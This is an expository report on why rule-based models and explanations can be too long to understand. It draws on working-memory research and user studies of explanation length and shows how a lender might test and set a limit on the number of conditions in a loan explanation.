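# Sparse explanations, and why rule-based models can still be too complex to understand

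## What makes an explanation sparse, and why length matters

A rule-based model makes predictions with if-then statements, such as "if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse the loan". A learning algorithm usually derives the statements from records of past cases. Such models appeal to people who have to justify decisions about loans, medical treatment or parole, because anyone can print and read the whole model. Their opposite is the black box, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand.

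A model can be fully open to inspection and still be too long to understand. Suppose a lender has two sets of rules for refusing loans, one with 5 rules and one with 5,000, both written out in full. A loan officer can read the five in a minute, see which of them fit an applicant, and work out what would have happened had the applicant earned more. With the 5,000, at ten seconds a rule, the same officer needs nearly fourteen hours to confirm that no rule applies to one person, even if each rule is easy to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) make the same comparison with decision trees of 5 and 5,000 nodes in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, and find it hard to imagine any reasonable notion of "interpretable" under which the two trees are equally interpretable.

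A model or an explanation with few parts is usually called *sparse*. Much confusion comes from not saying which of the two is meant.

### Rule lists, rule sets and decision trees

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides. Some authors call it a decision list. A small one for loans might run:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
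2. Otherwise, if income is above $40,000, approve.
3. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, refuse.

Anyone left over gets the loan. The order of the rules matters. Rule 2 approves an applicant with a clean payment record, an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000, even though her debts exceed half of her income. If rules 2 and 3 were swapped, the model would reject her.

A rule set, or decision set, is an unordered collection of if-then rules. In the common version, the model gives its positive prediction (here, "refuse") if at least one rule fits. The same loan policy takes two rules: refuse anyone who missed a payment, and refuse anyone whose income is $40,000 or less and whose debts exceed half their income. The debt rule now has to include the income condition, which the list handled through the order of its rules.

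A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. The tree for the loan policy starts with whether the applicant has missed a payment. "Yes" leads to refusal, while "no" leads to a question about income and then, for people with lower incomes, one about debts. The tree has three questions and four end points, called leaves.

The three forms translate into one another. As Rudin and colleagues point out, every rule list is a one-sided tree, and writing each path from the top of a tree to a leaf as a rule turns any tree into a rule list. The leaves of a tree also make up a rule set. Rudin and colleagues draw all three forms for one task, predicting who will be arrested within two years of release, using a dataset that the news organisation ProPublica assembled.

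### Model size, explanation size and faithfulness

Model size is the number of parts in the whole model, such as rules, conditions, leaves, or the non-zero weights in a model that adds up weighted features. Explanation size is the number of features or conditions in the explanation of one prediction. The loan tree has four leaves for every applicant, but the explanation has one condition for an applicant who missed a payment and three for an applicant who passes all three tests.

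Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. If every question has two answers and every path has twelve questions, the tree has 2 to the power 12, or 4,096, leaves, but any one applicant answers only twelve questions. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down needs at most those twelve answers, while an auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever treats two similar groups differently has to examine all 4,096 leaves. Lage and colleagues leave open whether designers should first reduce the number of nodes or shorten the paths. The answer presumably depends on whether the designers have the applicant or the auditor in mind.

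Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and it doesn't depend on the explanation's size. Suppose an applicant has small debts but missed a payment, and the bank tells her that her debts were too high. That explanation is false, even though it has only one condition. The printout of 5,000 rules is entirely faithful but nearly useless to her.

Faithfulness is hardest to maintain when the explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending that can require over 130 variables. They say ProPublica found that race was important in an approximation of COMPAS and inferred that it was important in COMPAS itself, beyond age and criminal history. They call this inference faulty but add that how COMPAS depends on race is still unclear.

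An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues, in a study that Lage and colleagues describe, separated soundness (nothing but the truth) from completeness (the whole truth). Rudin and colleagues imagine an estate agent who tells a buyer that a house's price is due to the roof and the backyard, without explaining how either affected it. This explanation is sound but incomplete. A short explanation of a long model can also be sound, but it has to leave something out, and the practical question is how much the reader can do without.

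### Simulatability

Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind a prediction. The loan officer with 5,000 rules cannot do this. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition restrict it to a range of only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since 5 rules and 5,000 are three orders of magnitude apart. Because trees have both a total size and a path length, he suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation behind a single prediction.

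He argued that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that "unwieldy rule lists" and deep trees could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network.

Part of the reason rule models have such a good reputation is probably another property that Lipton distinguishes, *decomposability*. A model is decomposable when each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense by itself. The 5,000-rule set is decomposable because each rule is readable, but it is not simulatable. A person who samples a few rules will notice only that they are readable.

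"Simulatability" is still used in two senses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's sense, that a human should be able to inspect the entire model and calculate its output, subject to the mental effort of tracing a decision path. Its experiments cap the depth of decision trees to make this possible. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses the word for how much explanations help a simulator, which may be a language model standing in for a person, predict another model's outputs. The paper treats this as a measure of usefulness, distinct from internal faithfulness. A claim of "simulatability" in a model's documentation may therefore be about the model's size or about how well readers, human or not, predicted its behaviour, so it helps to check which is meant.

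### The argument from limited memory

The case for short explanations usually rests on a claim about the human mind. Set out in steps, it goes:

1. An explanation does its work only if a person can reason with it, for instance to catch a mistyped input or to see what would have changed the outcome.
2. People reason with the help of working memory, the store that keeps information at hand while they process it, and this store holds only a few items.
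3. So beyond some length an explanation fails, even if every word of it is true.

Rudin and colleagues write that sparsity is useful because humans can handle only 7±2 "cognitive entities" at the same time. The number comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), and the experiments behind it did not involve rules or explanations.

Miller drew on two main kinds of experiment. In one, listeners heard a tone and identified it by number. They never confused two or three tones, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. However many tones the experimenter added, listeners could sort them into only about six classes without error. Other researchers found about five classes for loudness and four for saltiness. Across all the single dimensions Miller could find, the average was about 6.5 categories and the range was 3 to 15. In the other kind of experiment, people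 heard a list at one item a second and then repeated it. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words.

Miller distinguished between these results. Judgements of a single tone are limited by the amount of information, which he measured in bits (one bit is what it takes to choose between two equally likely alternatives). Immediate memory is limited by the number of *chunks*, his word for familiar units, almost regardless of how much information each chunk carries. He wrote that treating the two limits as one process is "a fundamental mistake", and he suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His findings therefore give little support to a design rule of seven conditions per explanation.

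Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, gave a more careful and lower estimate than Miller's seven, which he regarded as a rough figure and a rhetorical device. He gathered experiments in which people could not rehearse the items or combine them into larger units, for example because they had to keep repeating a single word during the presentation or because the display held too much to take in. People retained between three and five chunks, about four on average. Later experiments by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, gave about three chunks regardless of the length of the list or the size of the chunks. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* treats the definition and measurement of the limit as still under debate.

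A limit on how much people can remember doesn't by itself establish a limit on how well they can reason, but some evidence links the two. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* describes a strong relation between working memory capacity and reasoning ability, with lower-capacity people doing worse at reasoning and decision making. Because this finding concerns differences between people, it doesn't provide a maximum number of rules.

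In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) asked people to remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. People made more errors as the lists grew. Most often they gave a word from another position on the list, and very rarely a word that wasn't on it. He concludes that working memory capacity limits memory for the temporary links between items more than memory for the items themselves. If the same is true of rules, someone who reads a long list of them might remember that it had thresholds for income and debt but forget which threshold went with which outcome.

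### A page that stays in view

Cowan's own method raises a serious objection to all this. He excluded procedures in which a visual display stays visible during recall, because people can then report what they hold in mind, look again and take in more. A printed rule list also stays visible, so neither four nor seven can be the maximum number of rules a person is able to use from a page.

To trace a single case, the officer checks the first rule against the applicant, finds that it does not apply, and moves on to the next. She only has to remember that no rule has applied yet, whether the list has three rules or three hundred, and she can keep her place with a finger on the page. A list of 5,000 rules defeats her because tracing it takes fourteen hours, and time is Lipton's criterion.

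Working memory matters more when a reader is trying to understand the whole model. To tell whether two rules overlap, or whether one makes another unnecessary, the reader has to consider both together. Five rules form 10 pairs, and 5,000 rules form about 12.5 million. Even within one long rule, the reader has to remember which conditions have been met while reading the next. Cowan's estimate of about four chunks excludes tasks in which people must also store intermediate results like these, and he noted that some of those tasks are difficult with only three items. A reader who has to reason and remember at the same time may therefore be able to hold fewer than four chunks.

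Rudin and colleagues note that practitioners in healthcare and criminal justice often need to memorise the model. With practice, a doctor can store it in long-term memory, but at the bedside she has to work through the steps in her head without a written copy to look back at, so the argument from limited memory is strongest in these settings.

### What counts as one item

The other objection is about what counts as one item. *How should we measure chunks?* (Gilchrist, 2015) describes chunking as grouping information to compress it. For example, the eleven letters AWOLNASAMIA become three items for a person who recognises the acronyms. Miller thought this ability was more important than the number seven. He reported that the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits as single digits, and could then repeat about 40 binary digits, while an ordinary person can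 repeat nine.

Experts do something like this with material from their field. A doctor can see a large waist, raised blood pressure and raised fasting glucose as one thing, metabolic syndrome, while a patient sees three unconnected measurements. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* cites research in which the amount people hold in short-term memory varies with their expertise and the complexity of the material. A rule with six conditions may therefore be two items for one reader and six for another, so a limit on chunks can't be converted into a limit on conditions without specifying the reader.

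The writer of an explanation can supply chunks by defining a new term, such as "unstable finances", to replace four conditions, but readers may need practice before the term helps them. When Smith gave volunteers five or ten minutes to study his renaming schemes, their spans improved by less than he and Miller had expected, and Miller concluded that the translation has to be almost automatic before it helps. An applicant who reads a refusal letter once has no time to reach that point. Lage and colleagues, who use *cognitive chunk* for a newly defined concept in a rule set, also note that the definition shortens the text but gives the reader one more idea to process.

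People's limited memory is a reason to keep explanations short, but it doesn't determine how short they should be. A true explanation can still fail if it is too long, because a person needs time to work through it and has to keep many relations straight. Lage and colleagues reach much the same position. Psychology suggests some limit on capacity, but finding out how sparse an explanation should be requires experiments with actual explanations.

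### Where sparsity is the wrong measure

Sparsity would still differ from interpretability even if there were a well-founded limit on length. Rudin and colleagues, who have built many sparse models and advocate them, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. The modeller picks the constraints to suit the data. They may include sparsity, but also, for example, a requirement that a risk score never falls as a given input rises.

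For tabular data, where each column means something on its own (age, income, number of past strokes), they think sparsity should usually be one of the constraints. Memory is one reason, but they also point out that a model with 130 hand-typed inputs is more prone to typing errors than one with five, and a person can check five inputs. They add that COMPAS, despite its many inputs, does not seem more accurate than a very sparse decision tree that uses only a couple of variables.

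The same measure makes little sense for photographs. A classifier that looked at only a few pixels would be extremely sparse, but hardly anyone would feel they understood why it labeled a picture a dog. Rudin and colleagues prefer image models that compare parts of a new picture with parts of known ones, so that a person can see the comparison.

Models of tabular data can also be too sparse. Extremely small models are almost always less accurate, and Rudin and colleagues cite work by Elomaa and by Freitas on people's resistance to overly simple explanations of complex relations. A loan officer who knows that credit depends on many things may well distrust a model with only two conditions. For loans, Rudin and colleagues suggest building several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for history of default, and a larger model that combines their results. The combined model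 has more parts than a single sparse one, but each part is small and matches a division that lenders already use, so the reader gets the benefit of chunking without having to learn new chunks.

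## Deciding how long an explanation may be

Memory research does not provide a length limit that applies to printed rules, so a designer who wants one has to test readers. Usually, the experimenter gives people explanations of different lengths, asks questions about them, and records how long people take to answer and how often they are wrong. The results depend heavily on which questions the experimenter asks.

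### Three tasks that test understanding

Lage and colleagues test readers on three tasks. We can illustrate them using the loan list from the previous section and an applicant with a clean payment record, an income of $35,000 and debts of $20,000.

- *Simulation:* the reader works out what the model will decide. The applicant's debts exceed half her income, so the answer is "refuse".
- *Verification:* the reader also sees a decision and checks whether it agrees with the rules. If the bank had approved this applicant, the reader should notice the mismatch.
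- *Changed case*, which Lage and colleagues call counterfactual: the reader judges whether a change to one input would alter the result. With an income of $45,000 the applicant would get the loan.

People need explanations for different tasks. A clerk who checks letters before they go out uses them for verification. An applicant who wants to know what to do differently next time needs to know how changes to her case would affect the outcome. Being able to simulate the refusal she already has doesn't help her much.

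All three tasks require only the explanation and the case. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) call such tasks intrinsic and contrast them with extrinsic tasks, such as noticing that a system is about to make a mistake, which also require knowledge of the world. A loan officer could do every intrinsic task correctly with a rule set and still not notice that one of its rules is foolish.

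### What a line costs, and what a new concept costs

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments on rule sets, which they wrote by hand in the style of machine-learned ones. To keep readers from relying on prior knowledge, they invented two systems, one that recommends meals to aliens and one that recommends medicines. Each question concerned a different alien, so readers couldn't apply what they had learned about the previous one. An on-screen dictionary defined the terms, for instance by listing which foods count as grains.

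For each experiment, the researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped anyone who failed the practice questions and a few people who took more than five minutes over one question, which left between 52 and 70 people in each experiment. The results therefore describe people who had shown they could do the task, and the general public would presumably do worse.

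In two experiments, one with meals and one with medicines, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the outcome part of each line had 2 or 5 terms. Each additional line added about 1 second to the time readers took to answer correctly, and each additional term added about 2 seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in one of the two experiments.

Another pair of experiments varied the number of new concepts (1, 3 or 5). Each new concept added about 6 seconds in both domains. The last pair varied how often the same input condition appeared, from 2 to 5 times, and found no significant effect on time. This weakens the case for designing rule-learning methods to keep rules from sharing conditions, since readers seem hardly to notice the repetition.

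At these rates, a new concept takes a reader as much time as five or six lines. Going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24.

One second a line is much faster than the ten seconds a rule assumed earlier for the loan officer with 5,000 rules. Lage and colleagues point out that readers can scan the input side of a rule set for the words that describe their case and read only the matching lines carefully. If the rate held, 5,000 lines would take about 83 minutes instead of fourteen hours. But no one in these experiments read more than ten lines, and the rate may not apply to rules full of numerical thresholds, which are harder to skim than words like "rainy".

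Lage and colleagues expected that naming a recurring group of conditions would help readers, but it slowed them down by about 8 seconds in one domain and 13 in the other. Readers were faster when the conditions were spelled out wherever they occurred, in fewer but longer lines. The researchers suggest that readers may have to look in two places when a concept is named, or that the text may be harder to scan, but they didn't test either idea. Readers also first saw each definition in the question they had to answer, so they had no chance to learn it. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation. A defined term may therefore still help in a manual that a bank's staff use daily.

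The number of lines, concepts and repetitions had no significant effect on accuracy. This doesn't show that length is harmless, because the researchers had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so people who found a question hard could take longer. When the researchers asked for quick answers or set a time limit in the pilot studies, accuracy was much lower, and people guessed as time ran out.

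The kind of question mattered more than the length of the rule set. In the two experiments on length, changed-case questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, a bigger increase than going from 2 lines to 10. The odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter of those for simulation in one domain and less than a fifth in the other. On a five-point scale, participants rated questions about 0.4 points more difficult with eight more lines, and a full point more difficult with a changed case. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings may partly reflect pay, because people on a fixed fee earn more per hour when the questions are quick.

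The earlier experiments by Narayanan and colleagues used only the verification task, with 2, 6 or 10 lines, and the pattern was much the same. Extra lines and new concepts slowed readers more than repetition did. The two papers share most of their authors and use the same aliens, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a replication by another group would be.

In these experiments, each extra line made an explanation harder to use by about the same amount. The experiments found no length at which readers suddenly failed, so a designer who needs such a limit has to look at studies that gave readers less time or harder material.

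### When time is short

In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) had 186 participants play a soldier at a checkpoint who had to decide, under time pressure, whether an approaching vehicle was hostile. In the video clips, the vehicle reached the checkpoint in about 17 seconds, or about 28 if it slowed down. The decision depended on three facts: whether the vehicle had more than one occupant, whether it slowed down or stopped, and whether there was any other sign of a threat, such as an intelligence warning.

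Each participant learned one of three models. The shortest was a *fast-and-frugal tree*, which can give an answer after each question. For example, it lets a vehicle with several occupants pass with no further questions. In this report's terms, it is a rule list with three one-condition rules and a default. The second model, a complete tree, uses all three questions every time and has eight leaves. The third was a table listing the same eight combinations with a risk level for each. All three give the same decision in all eight situations, so any difference in performance comes from the presentation.

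| | Fast-and-frugal tree | Complete tree | Risk table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of trials needed to learn the model | 47 | 52.5 | 50.5 |
| Median error rate while applying it | 8.1% | 12.7% | 12.4% |
| Share who later reproduced it perfectly from memory | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

A participant counted as having learned the model after classifying each of the eight combinations correctly five times in a row, which takes at least 40 trials. Participants took a surprise memory test 12 to 15 minutes after the learning phase.

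By the paper's own statistics, the effects range from small to medium-to-large, although the abstract calls them all large. The difference in errors is near the bottom of that range, and the difference in recall between the short tree and the table is near the top. Cutting the tree from eight leaves to four still lowered the error rate by about a third, even though eight leaves is already a small model by most standards. Most participants were young adults with no military experience, so trained soldiers might show a smaller gap.

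Recall of the complete tree and the table also seemed to depend on how well participants handled numbers and risk, while recall of the short tree did not. If readers vary a lot in numeracy, a limit based on the average reader may be too high for many of them.

Several participants restated the model in their own words as a rule to shoot if there is one occupant and at least one other sign of hostility, and otherwise to let the vehicle pass. Eight users of the complete tree and nine users of the table did this, compared with one user of the short tree. When an explanation is too long, readers apparently make their own shorter version. The participants' version was correct, but the model used only three yes/no facts, which left little room for mistakes, and summarizing forty rules this way would be riskier.

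### Length of the path, size of the tree

The fast-and-frugal tree is smaller than the complete tree and has shorter paths, so the checkpoint experiment can't separate the effects of size and path length. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied the two separately in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* They asked 69 people, some experts in data mining and some novices, 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The tasks included classifying a case and validating a statement about the tree. For each question, they recorded the *question depth*, which is how far down the tree a person has to go to answer it, and which ranged from 1 to 7.

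Question depth affected comprehensibility most, ahead of the number of leaves, the number of branches at each question and the overall depth of the tree. Lage and colleagues left open whether to choose fewer nodes or shorter paths. For someone who wants to follow individual decisions, this result favors shorter paths. The result doesn't extend to an auditor who has to inspect a tree with hundreds of leaves, since the largest tree in the survey had only 11.

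### Tables, trees, lists and sets

A limit found for one format may not hold for another. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011). As Piltaver and colleagues describe the study, the participants were business students who had never used any of the formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence. The students did best with decision tables in which every case matches exactly one row.

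According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019), Huysmans and colleagues also found that students answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when models were larger. This relation was weaker in parts of the study. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that a model is no longer useful in practice beyond some threshold of complexity. Fürnkranz and colleagues object that the study doesn't report whether the students knew anything about the subject, so the students may have struggled with large models because the material was unfamiliar.

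Tables ranked first in that study but last in the memory test at the checkpoint, perhaps because the tasks differed. Keller and colleagues discuss Vessey's older theory that tables suit looking up a particular value and trees suit questions about how things relate. The business students could consult the table as they answered, but the checkpoint participants had to reproduce theirs from memory, and eight separate rows are harder to remember than a short sequence of questions.

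*Interpretable Decision Sets* by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) provides the main evidence on rule lists and rule sets. Lage and colleagues report that people in its user study described local decision boundaries (which cases fall on which side of a decision) faster and more accurately with rule sets than with rule lists. A likely reason is that the tenth rule in a list applies only to cases the first nine have missed, so a person who wants to say whom it covers has to take all nine into account, whereas the tenth rule in a set can be read alone. The disadvantage of lists may be much smaller for simulation, because a person who only wants the decision for one case can stop at the first rule that fits. The rules in a set also tend to be longer, as the loan example showed. A maximum of ten rules is therefore a different limit for a list than for a set.

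### Two features or eight

The experiments so far used rules, trees and tables. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a model that predicts an apartment's price by adding up its weighted features. They also included cases in which the model is badly wrong, which intrinsic tasks leave out.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments in New York. Four groups saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, presented either with its weights shown or as a black box. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the predictions were the same in every version, so again only the presentation varied. After practicing on ten apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would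 predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights of the eight-feature model were worst. They did worse even than people who saw no weights and relied on what they had learned from the practice apartments. So a complete and accurate explanation of the eight-feature model left people less able to simulate it than no explanation did. This comparison was not in the original research plan, but a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result.

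Better simulation did not lead to better use of the model. People with the clear two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although on ordinary apartments everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model. In the first experiment, they did report more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

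The last apartment was chosen to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people with a black box. The difference came from showing the weights, whether there were two or eight, so a shorter explanation did not prevent it.

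In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model. Those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who had seen the weights in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note when an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The researchers think that seeing the weights overloads people, who then miss what is odd about the case. If a bank wants its loan officers to catch the model's errors, asking for their own judgement first, or flagging unusual applicants, may help more than cutting the explanation from six conditions to four.

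### Readers who want more

Other studies appear to show that people find longer explanations better, though one of them is stronger evidence that familiarity matters than that size helps. In *User-oriented assessment of classification model understandability* (Allahyari and Lavesson, 2011), students compared pairs of trees and rule models and said which was easier to understand. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students favoured the larger models on data about labour agreements, which they could be expected to know about, and the smaller ones on data about contact lenses, an unfamiliar subject. Piltaver and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that complexity lowers understandability, and do not mention the result for labour agreements. The two accounts also differ on the number of students, which is 100 in one and 50 in the other.

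Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a study by Kononenko (1993) in which medical experts found the rules from a decision tree too short as explanations. They preferred a display that showed the weight of every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against the diagnosis.

Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that a distinction made by Michalski explains this preference. A *discriminative* rule gives just enough information to tell one class from the others, for example "if it has a trunk, it is an elephant". A *characteristic* rule lists what members of the class have in common. Elephants, for example, are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. The short rule identifies every elephant in the zoo but gives a poor idea of what an elephant is. Learning algorithms mostly look for discriminative rules.

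They tested the preference in a crowdsourced experiment. Participants saw 158 pairs of machine-learned rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule of about equal quality, and said which was more plausible. The rules were about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films, and poisonous mushrooms. In one mushroom pair, the shorter rule had a single condition about smell, and the longer rule had four conditions about gills, stalk, rings and spores. The researchers picked topics on which people could understand a rule but not judge whether it was true.

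People made 1,002 judgements about rules on four topics. They tended to prefer longer rules for cities and mushrooms, with rank correlations between length and plausibility of 0.20 and 0.37 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Length made no difference for traffic and films.

Part of the preference came from misreading "and". "Friends and colleagues" usually means everyone who is one or the other, so people may think a rule with more conditions covers more cases, when it covers the same number or fewer. The researchers repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with screening questions in which one rule contained two conditions that can't both be true. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 11% in the earlier experiment to 31% for cities, and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to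 0.28 for mushrooms. The rules in this experiment already stated that the conditions had to hold "simultaneously", so careful wording alone didn't prevent the mistake.

In a third experiment, on the film rules, participants saw how many films each rule covered and what share of them it predicted correctly. They favoured rules with a higher share (a correlation of 0.24) and paid no attention to the number of films. A rule that is right for 29 of 55 films therefore looks slightly better than one that is right for 518 of 995, though the second estimate is far more reliable. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and predict them more accurately, so printing these statistics beside each rule nudges readers towards the longer one.

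Lage and colleagues describe two other studies of how detail affects people who use a system. *Too much, too little, or just right?* (Kulesza and colleagues, 2013), the source of the distinction between soundness and completeness, found that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) found that very detailed explanations from systems that support clinical decisions increased trust but made people rely on the systems too much. People given short explanations, or none, did not over-rely on the systems but trusted them less.

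### Preference, plausibility, speed and correct use

Much of the conflict between these studies disappears once we separate the outcomes they measured. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. Their participants judged plausibility and never applied a rule to a case. Allahyari and Lavesson also collected opinions. Lage and colleagues measured speed and accuracy, and the checkpoint study measured errors and recall. A longer rule could take more time to apply, cause more errors under pressure, and still look more convincing.

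What people say about a model is a weak guide to how they use it. In the apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in a model but followed it no more closely. Similarly, a survey in which 80% of customers call an explanation clear is evidence of how the explanation comes across, but it can't show that they could say what would have changed the decision.

Plausibility also matters, because a doctor who thinks a rule has too few conditions to be believable will ignore it even if she can apply it perfectly. But a designer should be careful about adding conditions to win acceptance. In the rule pairs, the longer versions were no more accurate, and some of the people who preferred them had misread them. Extra detail that raises trust without helping anyone spot errors is close to what Bussone and colleagues warn about.

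The finding by Kulesza and colleagues is harder to set aside, because it concerns how accurately people understand a system rather than which explanation they prefer. The most plausible way to reconcile it with the other findings is that understanding a whole system takes a fuller explanation than handling one decision, and that people who will use the system repeatedly have time to study one. This is a guess, since none of these studies varied explanation length and study time together, but it suggests that setting a single limit for all readers would be a mistake.

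### Setting the limit

The experiments show how to find a limit on explanation length and what to watch for, but none gives one that a bank or hospital could adopt as it stands.

To set a length limit, a designer first describes the reader, the task and the time available in enough detail to recruit test readers and write questions for them. For example, "An applicant with no financial training can tell, within two minutes of opening the letter, whether paying off a given debt would have changed the result" is specific enough, while "Customers should understand the decision" is too vague. The applicant's task is a changed-case task, the kind on which Lage's participants did worst, so a designer who tested the letter with simulation questions instead would probably set the limit too high.

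Test readers should resemble the real ones in the ways that affected the results above, especially familiarity with the subject and skill with numbers. Colleagues from the data science team are easy to recruit but nearly useless for this purpose. Given the screening results for "and", the test should also include a few questions that check whether readers understand that all the conditions must hold. Readers who fail these questions should stay in the test if the letters will go to people like them, even though a laboratory would exclude them.

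Estimates of how much time readers have should come from observation where possible. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two experienced clinicians spent an average of about 17 seconds on one type of explanation and more than 30 on another, while thinking aloud for an interviewer. On a busy ward they may well have less time. The test has to limit readers to the time they would have, because otherwise they can make up for a long explanation by working more slowly, and the effect of length on errors may not show.

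The designer then prepares explanations of several lengths, for example 2, 4, 6 and 8 conditions, and assigns readers to them at random. As in the apartment and checkpoint experiments, every version should cover the same decisions, or readers may do better with one only because its cases are easier. Format, wording and the number of newly defined terms should also stay fixed. If the explanation has to define terms, the designer should test their number separately, because each one may burden the reader more than several extra lines. The test should also include a group that sees no explanation, because showing the eight weights in the apartment experiment turned out worse than showing nothing. If readers are supposed to catch errors, some of the cases must contain them.

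Before looking at the results, the designer decides what error rate is tolerable. Suppose a bank wants at least 85% of applicants to answer correctly within two minutes, and 200 people read each version. The shares of correct answers are 91% with 2 conditions, 90% with 4, 87% with 6 and 71% with 8. The limit is then 6. The bank has reason to choose 6 conditions over 2, even though 2 scored highest, because the first three scores are too close to tell apart and the longer explanation gives the applicant more of the truth. Only the drop of 16 percentage points between 6 and 8 conditions is clear. It is about four times its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference varies by chance from sample to sample.

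A smaller pilot can easily miss this. With 20 readers per version, the standard error of the same difference is about 13 points, so a drop of 16 could well be due to chance. A small pilot is still useful for finding confusing words and checking whether readers run out of time, but it is not enough to support a claim that 8 conditions are as good as 6.

Sometimes performance declines gradually, with no clear drop. In Lage's timings, for example, each line added about a second. The designer can then base the limit on the tolerable error rate or the available time, and it is honest to record that the cut-off was a choice. If even the shortest version falls below the target, length was probably not the main problem. The designer can try a different format, remove defined terms, or ask whether the reader needs to perform that task at all. For example, a bank could tell an applicant which change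 would have led to approval, rather than leaving her to work it out from the rules.

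## Finding out how much of a rule model a reader must follow

A bank that has set a limit of six conditions still has to decide which conditions to count. Anyone can look up the rule that determined the decision and count its conditions, but that count can be too low or too high.

In the loan list, rule 3 refuses the applicant with a clean payment record, an income of $35,000 and debts of $20,000. Its only condition is that her debts exceed half her income. But rule 2 would have approved her with the same debts if she had earned more than $40,000, so the refusal also depends on an income threshold that doesn't appear in rule 3.

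In the loan tree, the same applicant gives three answers before she is refused: no missed payment, an income of $40,000 or less, and debts above half her income. This time the count is too high. Her clean record made no difference, because the tree also refuses everyone who missed a payment. A letter listing all three answers as reasons might make her think her clean record counted against her.

Her refusal depends on two facts. The rule that decided it contains only one of them, while the path through the tree contains both and a third, irrelevant fact.

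### What "otherwise" leaves unwritten

In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) write the effect of a list's order as a formula. For rule k to decide a case, all the conditions of rule k must be true, and each earlier rule must have at least one false condition, a requirement that a printed list shortens to the word "otherwise".

Suppose every rule has three conditions, and an auditor wants to describe the people covered by the tenth rule without referring to the other nine. Each earlier rule can fail in three ways, because any one of its conditions may be false. Two earlier rules can fail in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and nine can fail in 3^9 = 19,683. Each combination, together with the tenth rule's conditions, makes a separate rule with up to twelve conditions.

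The true number is often lower, because the earlier rules may share conditions or contradict one another. But if all 27 of their conditions concern different features, the auditor needs every combination. For each one, there is a possible applicant for whom exactly those nine conditions are false, so no other combination covers that applicant.

Explaining one decision takes far less. One false condition from each earlier rule is enough to prove that the rule didn't apply, so explaining a refusal under the tenth rule takes at most twelve conditions, nine from the earlier rules and three from the tenth. Sometimes a single fact, such as a clean payment record, rules out several earlier rules. But the maximum of twelve is four times the number in the printed rule and twice the bank's limit.

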